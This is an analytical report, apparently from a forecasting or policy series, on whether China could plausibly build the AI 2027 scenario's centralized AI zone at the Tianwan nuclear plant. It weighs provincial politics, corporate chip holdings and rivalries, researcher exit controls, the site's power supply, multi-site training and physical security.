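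Other provinces would lose the chips they expect. By the scenario's figures, China has about 3 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, before the zone has any, and about 3.3 million outside the zone in August 2027, so all the other data centers in the country would gain only about 300,000 in total. Inner Mongolia alone added roughly that many in the past two years, if its official figures use 16-bit arithmetic. Ulanqab has signed 109 computing projects worth more than 700 billion yuan, and a large share of them would have no chips to install. Local governments and state banks would be left with the debts, and Beijing might have to rescue some of them.

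A zone in Jiangsu would also reverse two of the central government's policies. The NDRC presented East Data West Computing as a way to narrow the gap between rich and poor regions, and Jiangsu is one of the richest provinces. Ma (2026) argues in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* that Beijing now wants data centers in the west to use up wind and solar power that the grid can't absorb. The largest clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, where this surplus is among the worst in the country.

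A giant site in Inner Mongolia would cause much less political trouble with the provinces. It would fit the energy plans and regional policy, and it could use land, power lines and buildings already there. Other provinces would still lose chips, but Beijing could present the decision as the next stage of a program they have supported since 2022. Provincial politics is therefore a stronger objection to Tianwan than to a single site in general.

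## Can rival companies, their chips and their researchers be merged?

Chinese companies own or rent most of the chips that a national project would need, and they employ many of the country's best AI researchers. These companies compete with each other, answer to shareholders and have promised computing power to customers. Beijing is good at stopping companies from doing things, but a merger would require it to make rivals work together on difficult research.

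### Who holds what in late 2026

The largest private owners of chips are internet companies that also rent out computing power. Alibaba is the biggest seller, with 42% of China's AI cloud market in the first half of 2026, according to Frost & Sullivan figures in Jinrongjie's *机构：阿里云占中国全栈AI云服务市场份额42%* (2026). Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, came second, followed by Baidu, Tencent and SenseTime. The market covers rented chips, development tools and ready-made models. Customers spent 58.1 billion yuan in those six months, almost as much as Frost & Sullivan counted for all of 2025 in IT168's *沙利文全栈AI云服务报告：阿里云占比40.1%，超第二至第四名总和* (2026). In the narrower market for access to language models, the research firm IDC puts Alibaba's share at 46.6%, the start-up Zhipu's at 10.6% and Volcano Engine's at 10.2%, according to Wallstreetcn's *IDC：阿里云占中国大语言模型MaaS市场份额46.6%，位居第一* (2026).

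These shares measure sales, so they leave out the chips that companies use for their own products. ByteDance, which runs the Doubao chatbot and China's version of TikTok, probably has much more computing power than its sales suggest.

| Holder | Who controls it | Position in 2026 | Chip suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Private, listed | Largest AI cloud | Nvidia, its own T-Head unit |
| ByteDance | Private | Second-largest AI cloud | Nvidia, Huawei, Cambricon, its own designs |
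| Baidu | Private, listed | Third-largest AI cloud | Includes its own designs |
| Tencent | Private, listed | Fourth-largest AI cloud, investor in DeepSeek | Nvidia, Huawei, Enflame |
| Huawei | Private | Largest Chinese supplier of AI chips | Itself |
| China Mobile, China Telecom | State | Planned operators of the national network, investors in DeepSeek | Huawei, for China Telecom's latest model |
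| DeepSeek | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng | Leading laboratory with growing state investment | Nvidia, Huawei |
| Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax | Founders and outside investors | Leading start-ups | Zhipu and Moonshot rely partly on chips overseas |

The state carriers do some research of their own. In early December China Telecom released a model with 285 billion parameters, which it had trained on 8,192 of Huawei's 910C chips, according to *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속* (Jeong, 2026). At AI 2027's conversion rate for Huawei chips, that cluster equals about 3,300 H100s, which is tiny compared with the zone.

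A Chinese national project could not count on using some of the most important chips, because they are outside China. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, found that Chinese laboratories still trained their best models largely on advanced Nvidia hardware accessed through partners abroad. In November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on such remote access. Zhipu fell behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026).

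DeepSeek has some of the features of AI 2027's DeepCent. In October it raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) from technology companies and powerful state institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. A Chinese summary, Zhidongxi's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), reports that Tencent put in 10 billion yuan, as it had in the first round, and that China Mobile, China Telecom and the state-owned chip manufacturer SMIC also invested. State investors supplied 27% of the October money, up from 2% in the first round, and 19% of the total across both rounds.

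Those percentages imply a first round of about 50 billion yuan, so the national AI fund's 1 billion yuan made up nearly all of the state's money in it. The percentages are shares of the money DeepSeek raised, and the state's share of the company may be much smaller. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported in June that Liang was leading the first round himself, which would keep him in control. Graylin and colleagues already call DeepSeek partly state-owned, and they think investors value it so highly partly because they expect the state to support it.

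One laboratory now has its rival Tencent, two state carriers and a chip manufacturer among its shareholders. That would make it a natural leader for a national project. But Tencent still develops its own models and buys its own chips, so its investment has not pooled the two companies' resources.

### What the companies would have to give up

Alibaba has the most to lose. Its cloud business took in 61 billion yuan between July and September, 53% more than a year earlier, and its AI customers include carmakers, financial firms and biotech companies. Rao (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, reports that chief executive Eddie Wu expects cloud revenue to grow another 30–45% in the coming year. AI 2027's plan mostly leaves existing machines alone, but Alibaba could hardly grow that fast if 80% of China's new chips went elsewhere.

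Taking only unused machines would upset fewer people, but most idle machines don't have the chips a frontier laboratory wants. Paying customers are already using those chips. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) found that advanced chips were scarce while some weaker ones sat unused, partly because of incompatible software and poor scheduling. Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, similarly told an industry meeting in November that China has a surplus and a shortage at the same time, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026).

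Ownership doesn't change hands in AI 2027, so on paper Beijing wouldn't need to compensate shareholders. But someone would still have to pay for new chips, and private companies are funding much of China's AI buildout because they expect to profit from it. Alibaba's capital spending was 118 billion yuan ($18 billion) in the six months to September, more than DeepSeek's October funding round and about twice the national AI fund. At that pace, Alibaba would spend 236 billion yuan a year, while the draft national network plan averages 400 billion a year for the whole country.

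Wu has said that Alibaba expects to recover its AI investments within three years. If its chips went to Tianwan, Alibaba would cut its orders unless Beijing forced it to keep buying or paid for the chips itself. Beijing could afford to pay, but the plan would then cost much more than AI 2027 suggests. Taking the chips would also upset the investors who bought HK$80 billion of new Alibaba shares in August, when the company said that all the proceeds would go to its own AI. Chinese companies would then find it harder to raise money in Hong Kong.

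The companies have also built their systems around different chips. Tencent backs the chipmaker Enflame, Alibaba has T-Head, and ByteDance designs some of its own. Their engineers have spent a lot of time adapting models to this hardware, and a merged project would have to abandon some of that work. Common software would help. Jeong reports that FlagOS, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, supports 35 chips from 21 manufacturers, so developers can run one model on different makers' hardware. Combining mixed chips in a single cluster is still difficult, even with FlagOS.

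The laboratories would have less trouble sharing model weights. Several already publish weights for anyone to download, so this part of AI 2027's schedule is easier than it sounds. Their working methods are harder to share. A laboratory's staff know which experiments failed, how to clean the data and how to keep a large training run from crashing, and much of this knowledge is in their heads. Zhipu and Alibaba sell to some of the same customers, so neither would want to teach the other what it knows. An order to share would be hard to enforce because officials wouldn't know what a company had left out.

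Some of the merging may happen through the market. Graylin and colleagues saw far fewer models at Shanghai's main AI conference in July 2026 than the 100-plus shown a year earlier, and they describe consolidation as well advanced. Fewer companies would be easier to bring together, but the survivors would be those with the most customers and money, which also have the best reasons to refuse a merger.

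### Who buys the new chips

In AI 2027, over 80% of China's new chips go to the zone from mid-2026. No single Chinese company buys close to that share. The four largest sellers of AI cloud services in 2025 (Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and SenseTime) together had 77% of the market. Cloud sales are only a rough guide to chip purchases, but the comparison suggests how much business one project would have to displace.

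China's AI chip supply is also divided among companies. IDC found that Nvidia had 34% of China's market for AI data center chips in the first half of 2026 and Huawei had 28%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). If Nvidia lost all its sales in China and other companies' sales stayed the same, Huawei would have 42% of the remaining market. To give one project 80% of what remained, Beijing would need all of Huawei's chips and about two-thirds of everyone else's.

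Some of those other suppliers belong to the companies that would lose out. Alibaba plans to start selling T-Head's next chip in early 2027, while the scenario's zone is filling up. Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) reports that Wu expects domestic computing power to become the main source of growth for Alibaba's cloud business.

Large clusters of Chinese chips are going to separate owners. Meituan, a food delivery company, trained a model in June on 50,000 Chinese chips. JD Cloud, part of the retailer JD.com, is planning a cluster of 100,000 with the chipmaker Moore Threads and will rent out some of the capacity, according to Global Times' *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster* (2026). *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Huawei chips at a new data center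 in Inner Mongolia, but this claim is not well sourced. If it is right, China's most obvious national champion is building in the region that official policy favors, far from the scenario's coastal site, as the scenario's critics would expect.

However, Beijing wouldn't have to negotiate with every buyer and chip designer, because most designers need the same factories. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) reports that 15 Chinese designers are competing for SMIC's most advanced production lines. The alternatives to SMIC are getting worse. AsiaOne reports that in November TSMC suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers after the United States tightened its rules, and steered the designers toward much older technology.

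Whoever divides up SMIC's capacity can largely decide which Chinese AI chips get made. The government could give Huawei nearly all of it and tell Huawei whom to supply. Alibaba and Tencent would keep their shareholders and data centers but would get few new chips. This is the most practical way for Beijing to direct most new chips to one organization, as in AI 2027's third claim, and American policy is making it easier.

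There was little sign of this in early December 2026. According to the Reuters sources, the companies were still choosing their own suppliers for 2027. Tencent expected Huawei to remain its largest Chinese supplier and might give more business to Enflame. ByteDance planned to keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon while spending more on its own designs. These plans would make little sense if the companies expected the state to take most of the supply.

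The restrictions that help Beijing ration chips also reduce the number available. Three of the Reuters sources expected AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and one expected Tencent to spend less in 2027 than in 2026. Wu told investors that Alibaba might lower its long-term target of 20 GW of data centers. Even if Beijing controlled every new chip, it might therefore fill the zone only slowly.

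### What Beijing's powers have achieved so far

Beijing already tells companies which chips they may buy. It required approval for purchases of Nvidia's H200 and ordered state-funded data centers to use Chinese chips. These rules have hurt Nvidia, but it was still the largest supplier in the first half of 2026, and Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027. Tencent is now considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, which Reuters' sources attribute to the new American restrictions. Beijing can use its rules to block purchases and steer some orders toward Chinese firms, but it hasn't used them to choose which laboratory gets the chips.

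The strongest evidence that the state can overpower its technology companies is its campaign against them between 2020 and 2022, after which none could expect to win an open fight with the Party. Singer and Sheehan describe how officials stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, at the last minute. Regulators then fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed in the United States. The government also destroyed most of the for-profit tutoring industry.

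But these were all cases of punishing companies or stopping something. Regulators accused Alibaba of having too much market power, so the campaign was partly an attempt to keep companies from growing too dominant. Regulators had less success when they demanded better behavior. A 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms required companies to spread "positive energy", which Singer and Sheehan consider too vague to enforce. It would be even harder to judge whether rival scientists are sharing their best ideas.

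The campaign also came at a confident point in the policy cycle that Singer and Sheehan describe, when the economy was growing quickly and China seemed to have caught up in AI. In the AI 2027 scenario China is behind, and being behind has previously made Beijing more careful with its companies.

During that campaign, the regulators set up a system for registering algorithms and learned what information to ask AI companies for and which interventions were technically possible. More recently, the internet regulator has been examining suspicions that DeepSeek and Moonshot passed their users' requests to Anthropic's Claude, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026). A regulator with this experience could inspect a merged project, but it would need somebody else to run it.

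Shareholdings give the state a quieter kind of influence. During the campaign, state bodies took board seats at some companies. The usual method is a "golden share", a small stake with special rights. In 2021, for example, a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a seat on its board. A director can see confidential plans, object to them and report back to officials. This helps the state steer one company, but it doesn't give two rivals a common research plan.

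The state can gain more influence by investing in companies than by holding a single board seat. Wency Chen (2026) writes in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* that the state has become China's biggest technology investor. Graylin and colleagues report that central and local governments want shares in AI start-ups, but that companies hoping to expand abroad often resist because state ownership can hurt them there. If companies can still refuse the state, nationalization has not gone very far. But as American restrictions tighten, these companies have less foreign business to protect.

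DeepSeek is the company the state is most likely to direct through investment. Its state shareholders could provide data centers through the carriers and chips through SMIC, and Liang already wants to build AGI. That would give Beijing a favored laboratory without a merger, though Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent would probably still have more chips for some time.

FlagOS is one of the more encouraging examples of joint research. A research institute got software working on chips from 21 competing companies. The companies had a reason to take part, since compatible software helps each of them sell chips. But a laboratory gains much less from giving its best training methods to a competitor.

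### Keeping researchers in the country

China's controls on researchers have become much stricter in 2026. From the start of the year, authorities limited foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to a Bloomberg report that InternetUA summarizes. In September they began telling some AI and chipmaking executives that their spouses and children also needed permission to leave, even for short trips, and they planned to extend this requirement to more people. Someone attending a conference abroad is less likely to stay there if their family can't follow.

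New national rules gave these controls a broader legal basis on September 15. They allow exit bans on people who endanger the country's "industrial or technological security" or break its rules on technology exports, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). The rules can also bar people who engage in illegal activities abroad from leaving again for six months to three years after they return. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said that only actual cases would show outsiders how widely China applies the rules. *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) notes that the rules can reach engineers and specialists as well as company founders.

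A government planning a closed research site would want these powers because they let it identify key people and keep them within reach. The powers could also be explained by officials' worry about losing technology and talent, which grew after Meta bought the Chinese-founded company Manus, a deal officials later undid. A country that wanted its private laboratories to keep competing inside China would use the same controls.

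So far the restrictions stop people from leaving the country. Nobody has reported an order to leave one laboratory for another, or to move to a particular city. The AI 2027 scenario depends on both, and being ordered to move would be much harder on families than having to ask permission for a holiday abroad.

### Getting good work out of them

Exit bans make emigration harder, but people can still leave before they become important enough for the list. Bloomberg's reporters expect the policy to make ambitious specialists choose early in their careers between staying in China and going abroad. Chinese researchers already working overseas would also have to consider whether they could leave again if they came home. A national project might keep today's top researchers but lose many of those it would need in 2030. That loss would matter less if AGI arrived in 2027.

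Researchers who dislike the zone could resign without emigrating, by taking a job in finance or at a robotics company. Beijing could forbid that too. Managers could check that people came to work and finished their tasks, but it would be much harder to tell whether someone had kept quiet about a promising idea.

This kind of initiative is especially valuable when chips are scarce, because officials can order engineers to make a model more efficient, but the engineers have to work out how. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, said in December that a lack of computing power had been the greatest constraint on the company's M4 model. To get more out of the chips it had, the team redesigned the whole system, from the structure of the model to the hardware.

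Cutting people off also slows the spread of know-how. Li, a researcher at the Singapore institute RSIS, expects travel and visa restrictions to affect students and mid-career engineers more than famous founders, who have the money and connections to keep moving. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li says in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), meaning the practical knowledge that people carry from job to job. A merger would let this knowledge spread more easily among Chinese laboratories, but sealing the site would stop it from reaching the project from anywhere else.

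Some researchers would join willingly. Many people in Chinese technology resent American restrictions, and Graylin and colleagues heard more complaints about export controls and blacklists than about tariffs. An appeal to help the country overcome these restrictions might work well, perhaps better than an appeal to build AGI first, since most of the laboratories the group visited treat AGI as one long-term goal among several. China has recruited scientists for secret projects before, but private employers weren't competing for those scientists as they are for AI researchers today.

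Computing power is probably Beijing's best recruiting tool. Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax all have good researchers but too little of it, and the November restrictions made their position worse. If Beijing offered a large, guaranteed supply of chips to anyone who joined a common project, some of these start-ups might accept. Alibaba and ByteDance would have much less reason to, because they have their own chips and chip designers.

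The companies most willing to merge would therefore bring researchers but few machines. The state carriers could supply machines from the data centers in the draft national plan, without taking chips from Alibaba's customers. This project would be a much smaller version of AI 2027's collective and would leave out the biggest private owners of compute. It would also take longer than the year or so the scenario allows, because the carriers still have to build most of those data centers and find chips for them.

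## Does one site beside a nuclear plant make technical sense?

Even if Beijing persuaded the provinces to give up their new chips and the companies to cooperate, the zone would need several gigawatts of steady electricity within months, and few places can supply that. A big nuclear plant can, which is the best practical reason for choosing Tianwan, on the coast at Lianyungang. The plant's seventh reactor entered commercial operation on December 1, 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Seventh unit at Tianwan site commissioned* (2026).

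### How much power Tianwan has

AI 2027 calls Tianwan the largest nuclear plant in the world, which is slightly premature but doesn't affect the prediction. World Nuclear News' *Tianwan moves step closer to becoming world's biggest nuclear power plant* (2026) ranks it second in November, with 7.9 GW of operable capacity against 8.2 GW at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Japan. In mid-2026, when China founds the zone in the story, Tianwan had six working reactors and about 6.6 GW, a little less than each of two other Chinese plants. An eighth reactor, due in 2027, will bring it to about 9.1 GW and make it the largest.

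Average output matters more than capacity, because reactors stop for refueling and maintenance. The seventh reactor should generate almost 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year, according to the Xinhua report *田湾核电7号机组正式投产* (Mao and Gao, 2026). All eight together should generate more than 70 billion, an average of about 8 GW. A zone drawing 4 GW all year would use 35 billion kilowatt-hours, about half the plant's output. If the eighth reactor were late, the zone would use nearly 60% of what the other seven produce.

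Tianwan's owner, the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC), says 550 billion kilowatt-hours is enough to supply 150 million Chinese households for a year. At that rate, the zone would use as much electricity as 9.5 million households. That is less than half a percent of China's electricity consumption in 2023, based on the total in World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in China*, so the shortage would be regional. Tianwan already sells its power to the East China grid, which would need other sources to replace what the zone took.

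New reactors would come too late. Replacing 35 billion kilowatt-hours would require three or four units like the seventh, which took five and a half years from the start of construction to commercial operation. Jiangsu would instead have to burn more coal and gas or import more power from other provinces. Imports are realistic, since China's main grid company plans to invest about 4 trillion yuan between 2026 and 2030 and already runs very high-voltage lines over long distances. But a grid that could bring Jiangsu several extra gigawatts could also deliver them to a data center elsewhere.

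### How much power the zone would need

AI 2027's figures for China imply 1,000 watts per H100-equivalent in February 2027 (2 GW for 2 million) and 800 watts in August (4 GW for 5 million). OpenBrain's network already uses 800 watts per H100-equivalent in late 2025. AI 2027 puts global AI power at 38 GW in 2026, or about 950 watts per H100-equivalent if Dean's forecast of 40 million is right. The scenario therefore gives China roughly average efficiency, even though more than half of the compute China adds before the zone opens comes from Huawei's 910C chips.

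Huawei sells these chips in a system called CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 of them with very fast connections. By published estimates, the system runs at about 300 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second) in 16-bit arithmetic and draws about 560 kilowatts, or 1,460 watts per chip including the networking. Its useful computing power is less certain. By rated speed, a 910C equals 0.79 of an H100, but AI 2027 counts it as only 0.4.

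The table applies both rates to a zone that uses only 910Cs and to one that gets half its compute from 910Cs and half from Nvidia chips at the scenario's 800 watts.

| Chips in the zone | Watts per H100-equivalent | 2 million (February 2027) | 5 million (August 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027's figures | 1,000, then 800 | 2 GW | 4 GW |
| Half Huawei, at 0.79 | 1,320 | 2.6 GW | 6.6 GW |
| Half Huawei, at 0.4 | 2,220 | 4.4 GW | 11.1 GW |
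| All Huawei, at 0.79 | 1,840 | 3.7 GW | 9.2 GW |
| All Huawei, at 0.4 | 3,640 | 7.3 GW | 18.2 GW |

The Huawei figures don't include cooling, which would typically add at least a fifth. Newer Huawei chips should do more work per watt, so the bottom row is probably too pessimistic for August 2027. Even so, the zone would need well over 4 GW unless China got many Nvidia chips. American restrictions and Beijing's preference for domestic chips make that supply less likely. Using the more favorable mixed figure and adding some cooling, the zone would need nearly all the output of eight reactors.

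4 GW of CloudMatrix systems would provide between 1.1 and 2.2 million H100-equivalents. This would still be a huge data center, though much less useful than the one in AI 2027. China's planners could accept that or find a site with more spare electricity.

### Reactors or the grid?

A data center next to a power plant can take electricity before it enters the wider grid. Tianwan's transmission lines already handle most of its 9 GW, so a government in a hurry could open the zone without waiting for new long-distance lines. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Abilene site takes around two years to build, and a long wait for power on top of that would make the scenario's schedule unworkable.

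Running the zone on the reactors alone would be a bad idea, however. If four reactors supplied it without a grid connection, an unplanned shutdown of one would cut its power by about a quarter. Training can also make demand swing sharply within seconds, because thousands of chips compute together and then wait together for data. Reactors can't adjust their output that fast, so the zone would need batteries or a strong grid connection to absorb the swings. In practice, it would be a grid customer located next to a nuclear plant.

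The price of electricity is a minor consideration. In 2013 the NDRC set a wholesale price of 0.43 yuan per kilowatt-hour for new nuclear plants, and the World Nuclear Association lists 2019 prices for three plants, all within 4% of that. At late-2026 exchange rates, 0.43 yuan is about 6.4 US cents, compared with 5.2 cents in Ulanqab. The difference would cost a 4 GW zone around $420 million a year, which is little for a project with tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips. These prices are old, and a customer next to the plant might get a better one, since Chinese nuclear companies have been free to negotiate prices with their customers since 2015.

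Ownership would not be much of an obstacle either. The company that runs Tianwan belongs to three state-owned companies, CNNC (50%), China Power Investment Corporation (30%) and Jiangsu Guoxin (20%), so Beijing could tell it whom to supply.

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that anyone planned to build such a site. CNNC described the seventh reactor as a source of steady power for the East China grid and did not mention computing. National policy favors planning power and data centers together. Zhao and colleagues report that in May 2026 the NDRC, the National Energy Administration and two other bodies issued a joint plan to give AI a secure, green and economical energy supply by 2027. But the showpiece projects under this policy use solar and wind power in the interior. Nuclear power could be added later, since the new Five-Year Plan sets a target of 110 GW of nuclear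 capacity by 2030, up from about 62 GW at the end of 2025.

### Which work needs chips close together

Training a large model repeats the same step many thousands of times. Groups of chips each take a different batch of examples and work out how every weight in the model should change. They then average these changes and update the weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, produces about 2 terabytes of changes at every step, and each group has to wait for the average before continuing.

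The chips in a group hold different parts of the same model and exchange intermediate results many times within a single step, so they need the fastest connections, over distances of meters. CloudMatrix provides these for 384 chips. A post in the forum discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* argues that Huawei could therefore build systems to rival Nvidia's over the next one to three years, if cost is no object and everything works. The same discussion criticizes AI 2027's compute forecast for largely ignoring Chinese chip production. If Huawei's engineers have solved the hardest part of the networking problem, their solution works within a single hall, and that hall could be anywhere in China with enough power.

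The other jobs in an AI laboratory need much less communication between computers. Researchers can run a hundred separate experiments in a hundred places. Copies of a finished model can answer customers or write training data without exchanging data with each other. In the AI 2027 scenario for March 2027, three of OpenBrain's data centers use copies of Agent-2 to generate training data while two others update its weights.

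Those five sites still have to send each other the new weights. AI 2027 puts the weights of Agent-3, the next model, at about 10 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second line could send in 13 minutes. That delay would hardly matter, since OpenBrain updates Agent-2 once a day. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and learns from the results. Much of that work consists of running copies of the model, which can happen at distant sites, so more of the work can be spread out as reinforcement learning takes up more of the compute.

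### Training across distant sites

Splitting a single training run between sites is the hard case. With a trillion weights, two sites joined by one 100-gigabit line would need 160 seconds to exchange the weight changes from each training step. If computing the step took 16 seconds, the chips would spend about 90% of their time waiting. A hundred such lines would cut the exchange to 1.6 seconds, and much of it could happen while the chips were computing. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has billions of dollars' worth of fiber cable for this reason.

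Chinese engineers have tested long-distance links of about this speed. The Future Network Test Facility is an experimental network that connects 40 cities, with guaranteed capacity and delay. According to *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by the data center contractor Introl, computers spread along it can supposedly reach 98% of the efficiency of a single site. Each training step takes about 16 seconds on the network and over 20 seconds more without it. At that rate, a run of 500,000 steps would take about 93 days with the network and more than 200 without it.

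The claim deserves some suspicion. Introl also reports that the network moved 72 terabytes of radio telescope data in under 1.6 hours, compared with 699 days on the regular internet. That implies an impressive speed of about 100 gigabits per second, but the baseline is very slow, at about 10 megabits per second, which is less than many home connections. And a result of 98% for one model doesn't carry over to a model a hundred times larger, which would have to exchange a hundred times as much data at each step.

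The sites can also exchange data less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for, say, 100 steps before the sites combine their results. In the example above, the two sites would then lose only about 9% of their time, even with one 100-gigabit line. But the copies become different between exchanges, so the model may learn a little less from the same computing. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used this method to train a model with 10 billion weights on up to 14 machines on three continents. Its chips were computing 83–96% of the time, depending on how far apart the machines were. That is very few machines, and frontier laboratories don't publish comparable figures for their own runs.

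So spreading compute across distant sites is less efficient, but perhaps not by much for a developer with good fiber and good engineers. China's ordinary computing network falls far short of that, since companies still ship hard drives across the country. But laying dedicated fiber among four or five big campuses could well be cheaper and quicker than finding 4 GW or more in one place.

### Mixed chips

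In AI 2027, DeepCent has several kinds of chips in one place and struggles to use them together. Mixing chips is difficult mainly because every group has to finish its work before the next step can begin. Suppose half the chips run at full speed and the other half at 60% of it. If every chip gets the same amount of work, the fast ones wait for the slow ones and the whole cluster runs at 60%. Its average speed is 80%, so a quarter of its capacity is wasted. Engineers can recover most of this by giving the slow chips fewer examples, but they must also deal with different memory sizes, number formats and networking equipment.

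The scenario's quick fix, with help from the stolen Agent-2, is plausible because the problems mostly involve programming and testing, and AI systems are now good at both. Real Chinese laboratories no longer need to steal a model to get such help, though the best model they can use may be weaker than a stolen one.

Mixed hardware weakens the case for a single site. The simplest way to use it is to keep each kind of chip in its own cluster and give each cluster a different job. Nvidia chips could do the main training run, for example, while Huawei chips generate data. Clusters that work separately don't need to be near each other. Moving them all to Tianwan would help only if engineers wanted to combine them in one enormous run, the use to which mixed chips are least suited.

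### What one site protects

In the story, OpenBrain manages with linked campuses, so the zone's main advantage is security. Stealing a 10-terabyte model would take 13 minutes over a 100-gigabit-per-second line and about three months over a 10-megabit-per-second one. A project that shares its newest weights among several sites every day needs the faster kind of line, which a thief could also use.

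In AI 2027, OpenBrain closes most of its outside connections after China steals Agent-2. Closing the links between the data centers doing the training would slow its research too much, so it adds encryption and monitoring. AI 2027 also mentions the cables' junction points as places where somebody might listen in. The zone avoids both problems. But encryption protects fairly well against eavesdropping, and a spy on the zone's staff could still describe a new training method to a handler. Two or three guarded campuses with private, encrypted lines would offer much of the same protection.

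The zone would also become less isolated as it grew, because someone would have to carry or send models out of it for DeepCent's other sites to run.

### What one site risks

Suppose any site has a 5% chance of a month-long shutdown in a given year. A country with all its AI compute at one site has a 5% chance of losing all of it for a month. If it split the compute equally among five sites whose failures were unrelated, it would have a 23% chance of losing at least one site, but almost no chance of losing all five. The average loss is the same in both cases, but a leader who thought a month's delay could decide the race would presumably prefer the five sites.

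The exception is a single training run that needs all five sites at once. A failure at any site can interrupt it, so spreading it out makes interruptions more common. Engineers save copies of the model during training and can restart from the latest one, perhaps with fewer chips. This is inconvenient but much better than having no chips to restart on.

An enemy could also cause failures deliberately. In AI 2027, the zone holds 60% of China's compute by August 2027, and it is on a coast that ships and submarines can approach. The reactors might give it some protection, because bombing a data center beside them would risk a release of radiation and a much wider war. But an attacker could instead target transformers, power lines and cooling equipment away from the reactor cores. These are easier to hit, and replacing large transformers can take a year or more. Cyberattacks and sabotage are more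 likely than missile strikes, and the zone's isolation would help much more against cyberattacks than against sabotage.

A nuclear accident is unlikely but would be unusually harmful at this site. The World Nuclear Association reports that China has never had an incident above level 2 on the seven-level international scale. A serious accident at Tianwan could force the evacuation of the data center and the housing next to it, where the story puts the country's best AI researchers. An accident elsewhere might also disrupt the project. After Fukushima in 2011, China's government ordered safety checks at every nuclear project and suspended approvals for new plants until October 2012. Japan went much further, and its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant generated no electricity for more than a decade from 2012. Beijing would be reluctant to shut down the reactors powering its most important project, and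 that reluctance is itself a safety concern.

Tianwan's ties to Russia are another weakness. Six of its eight reactors are Russian designs, and the Russian state company Rosatom supplied the first fuel for the two newest. This is not an urgent problem, because China has good relations with Russia and makes its own nuclear fuel. But Beijing is telling its companies to stop relying on foreign chips, and it would be odd to run the Chinese replacements on power from a plant with a foreign supplier when other large plants in China use Chinese reactors.

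Power is therefore a good reason to consider Tianwan, and security is a fair reason to consider a single site, but neither is strong enough to require the zone. A few guarded campuses near different power sources would be somewhat less secret and efficient, but would greatly reduce the risk of losing everything.

### The gigawatt sites China is building

Chinese companies are already planning data centers of a gigawatt or more. DeepSeek's plan is the closest to AI 2027's idea. *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia*, an article in The Energy Mag relaying a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, places the campus in Ulanqab and says part of it is expected to open by the end of 2027. DeepSeek has not announced the project, and its cost and chip suppliers are unclear. If the campus used only 910Cs, a gigawatt would power roughly 270,000 to 540,000 H100-equivalents before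 accounting for cooling, at most about a quarter of the zone's compute in February 2027.

DeepSeek seems unlikely to be absorbed into a closed national project soon. Forkast reports that it is preparing to list its shares in Shanghai, with a debut expected in the second quarter of 2027, the same months in which DeepCent is filling the zone with chips in AI 2027.

| Site | Who runs it | Reported scale |
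|---|---|---|
| Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | DeepSeek | 1 GW, partly open by the end of 2027 |
| Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | GDS, a private data center operator | About a gigawatt, with investment spread over five years |
| Several parks | China Mobile, a state carrier | Gigawatt-level parks, more than 7 GW contracted in total |
| Wuhu, Anhui | Huawei and the three state carriers | A "mega-cluster" smaller than OpenAI's Stargate |
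| Tianwan, in AI 2027 | DeepCent | 2 GW in February 2027, 4 GW in August |

GDS, which rents space to other companies, plans to spend more than 30 billion yuan ($4.5 billion) at Ulanqab and get over 80% of the electricity from green sources, according to BTW Media's *GDS builds GW-scale green-powered AI cluster in Ulanqab*. OpenAI's Abilene site costs $32 billion with its chips, so GDS's budget probably covers buildings and power equipment, and its customers will supply their own machines.

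China Daily reports 7 GW of contracted capacity for China Mobile, more than the zone's 4 GW, but that figure covers all the company's AI data centers, and contracted capacity may not be running yet. OODA Loop's *Stargate of China plan emerges to challenge US as AI superpower* quotes a supplier's executive as saying the projects at Wuhu were meant to "build the Stargate of China". Wuhu is part of Beijing's effort to organize the country's scattered data centers, and the cluster's four operators each have their own customers.

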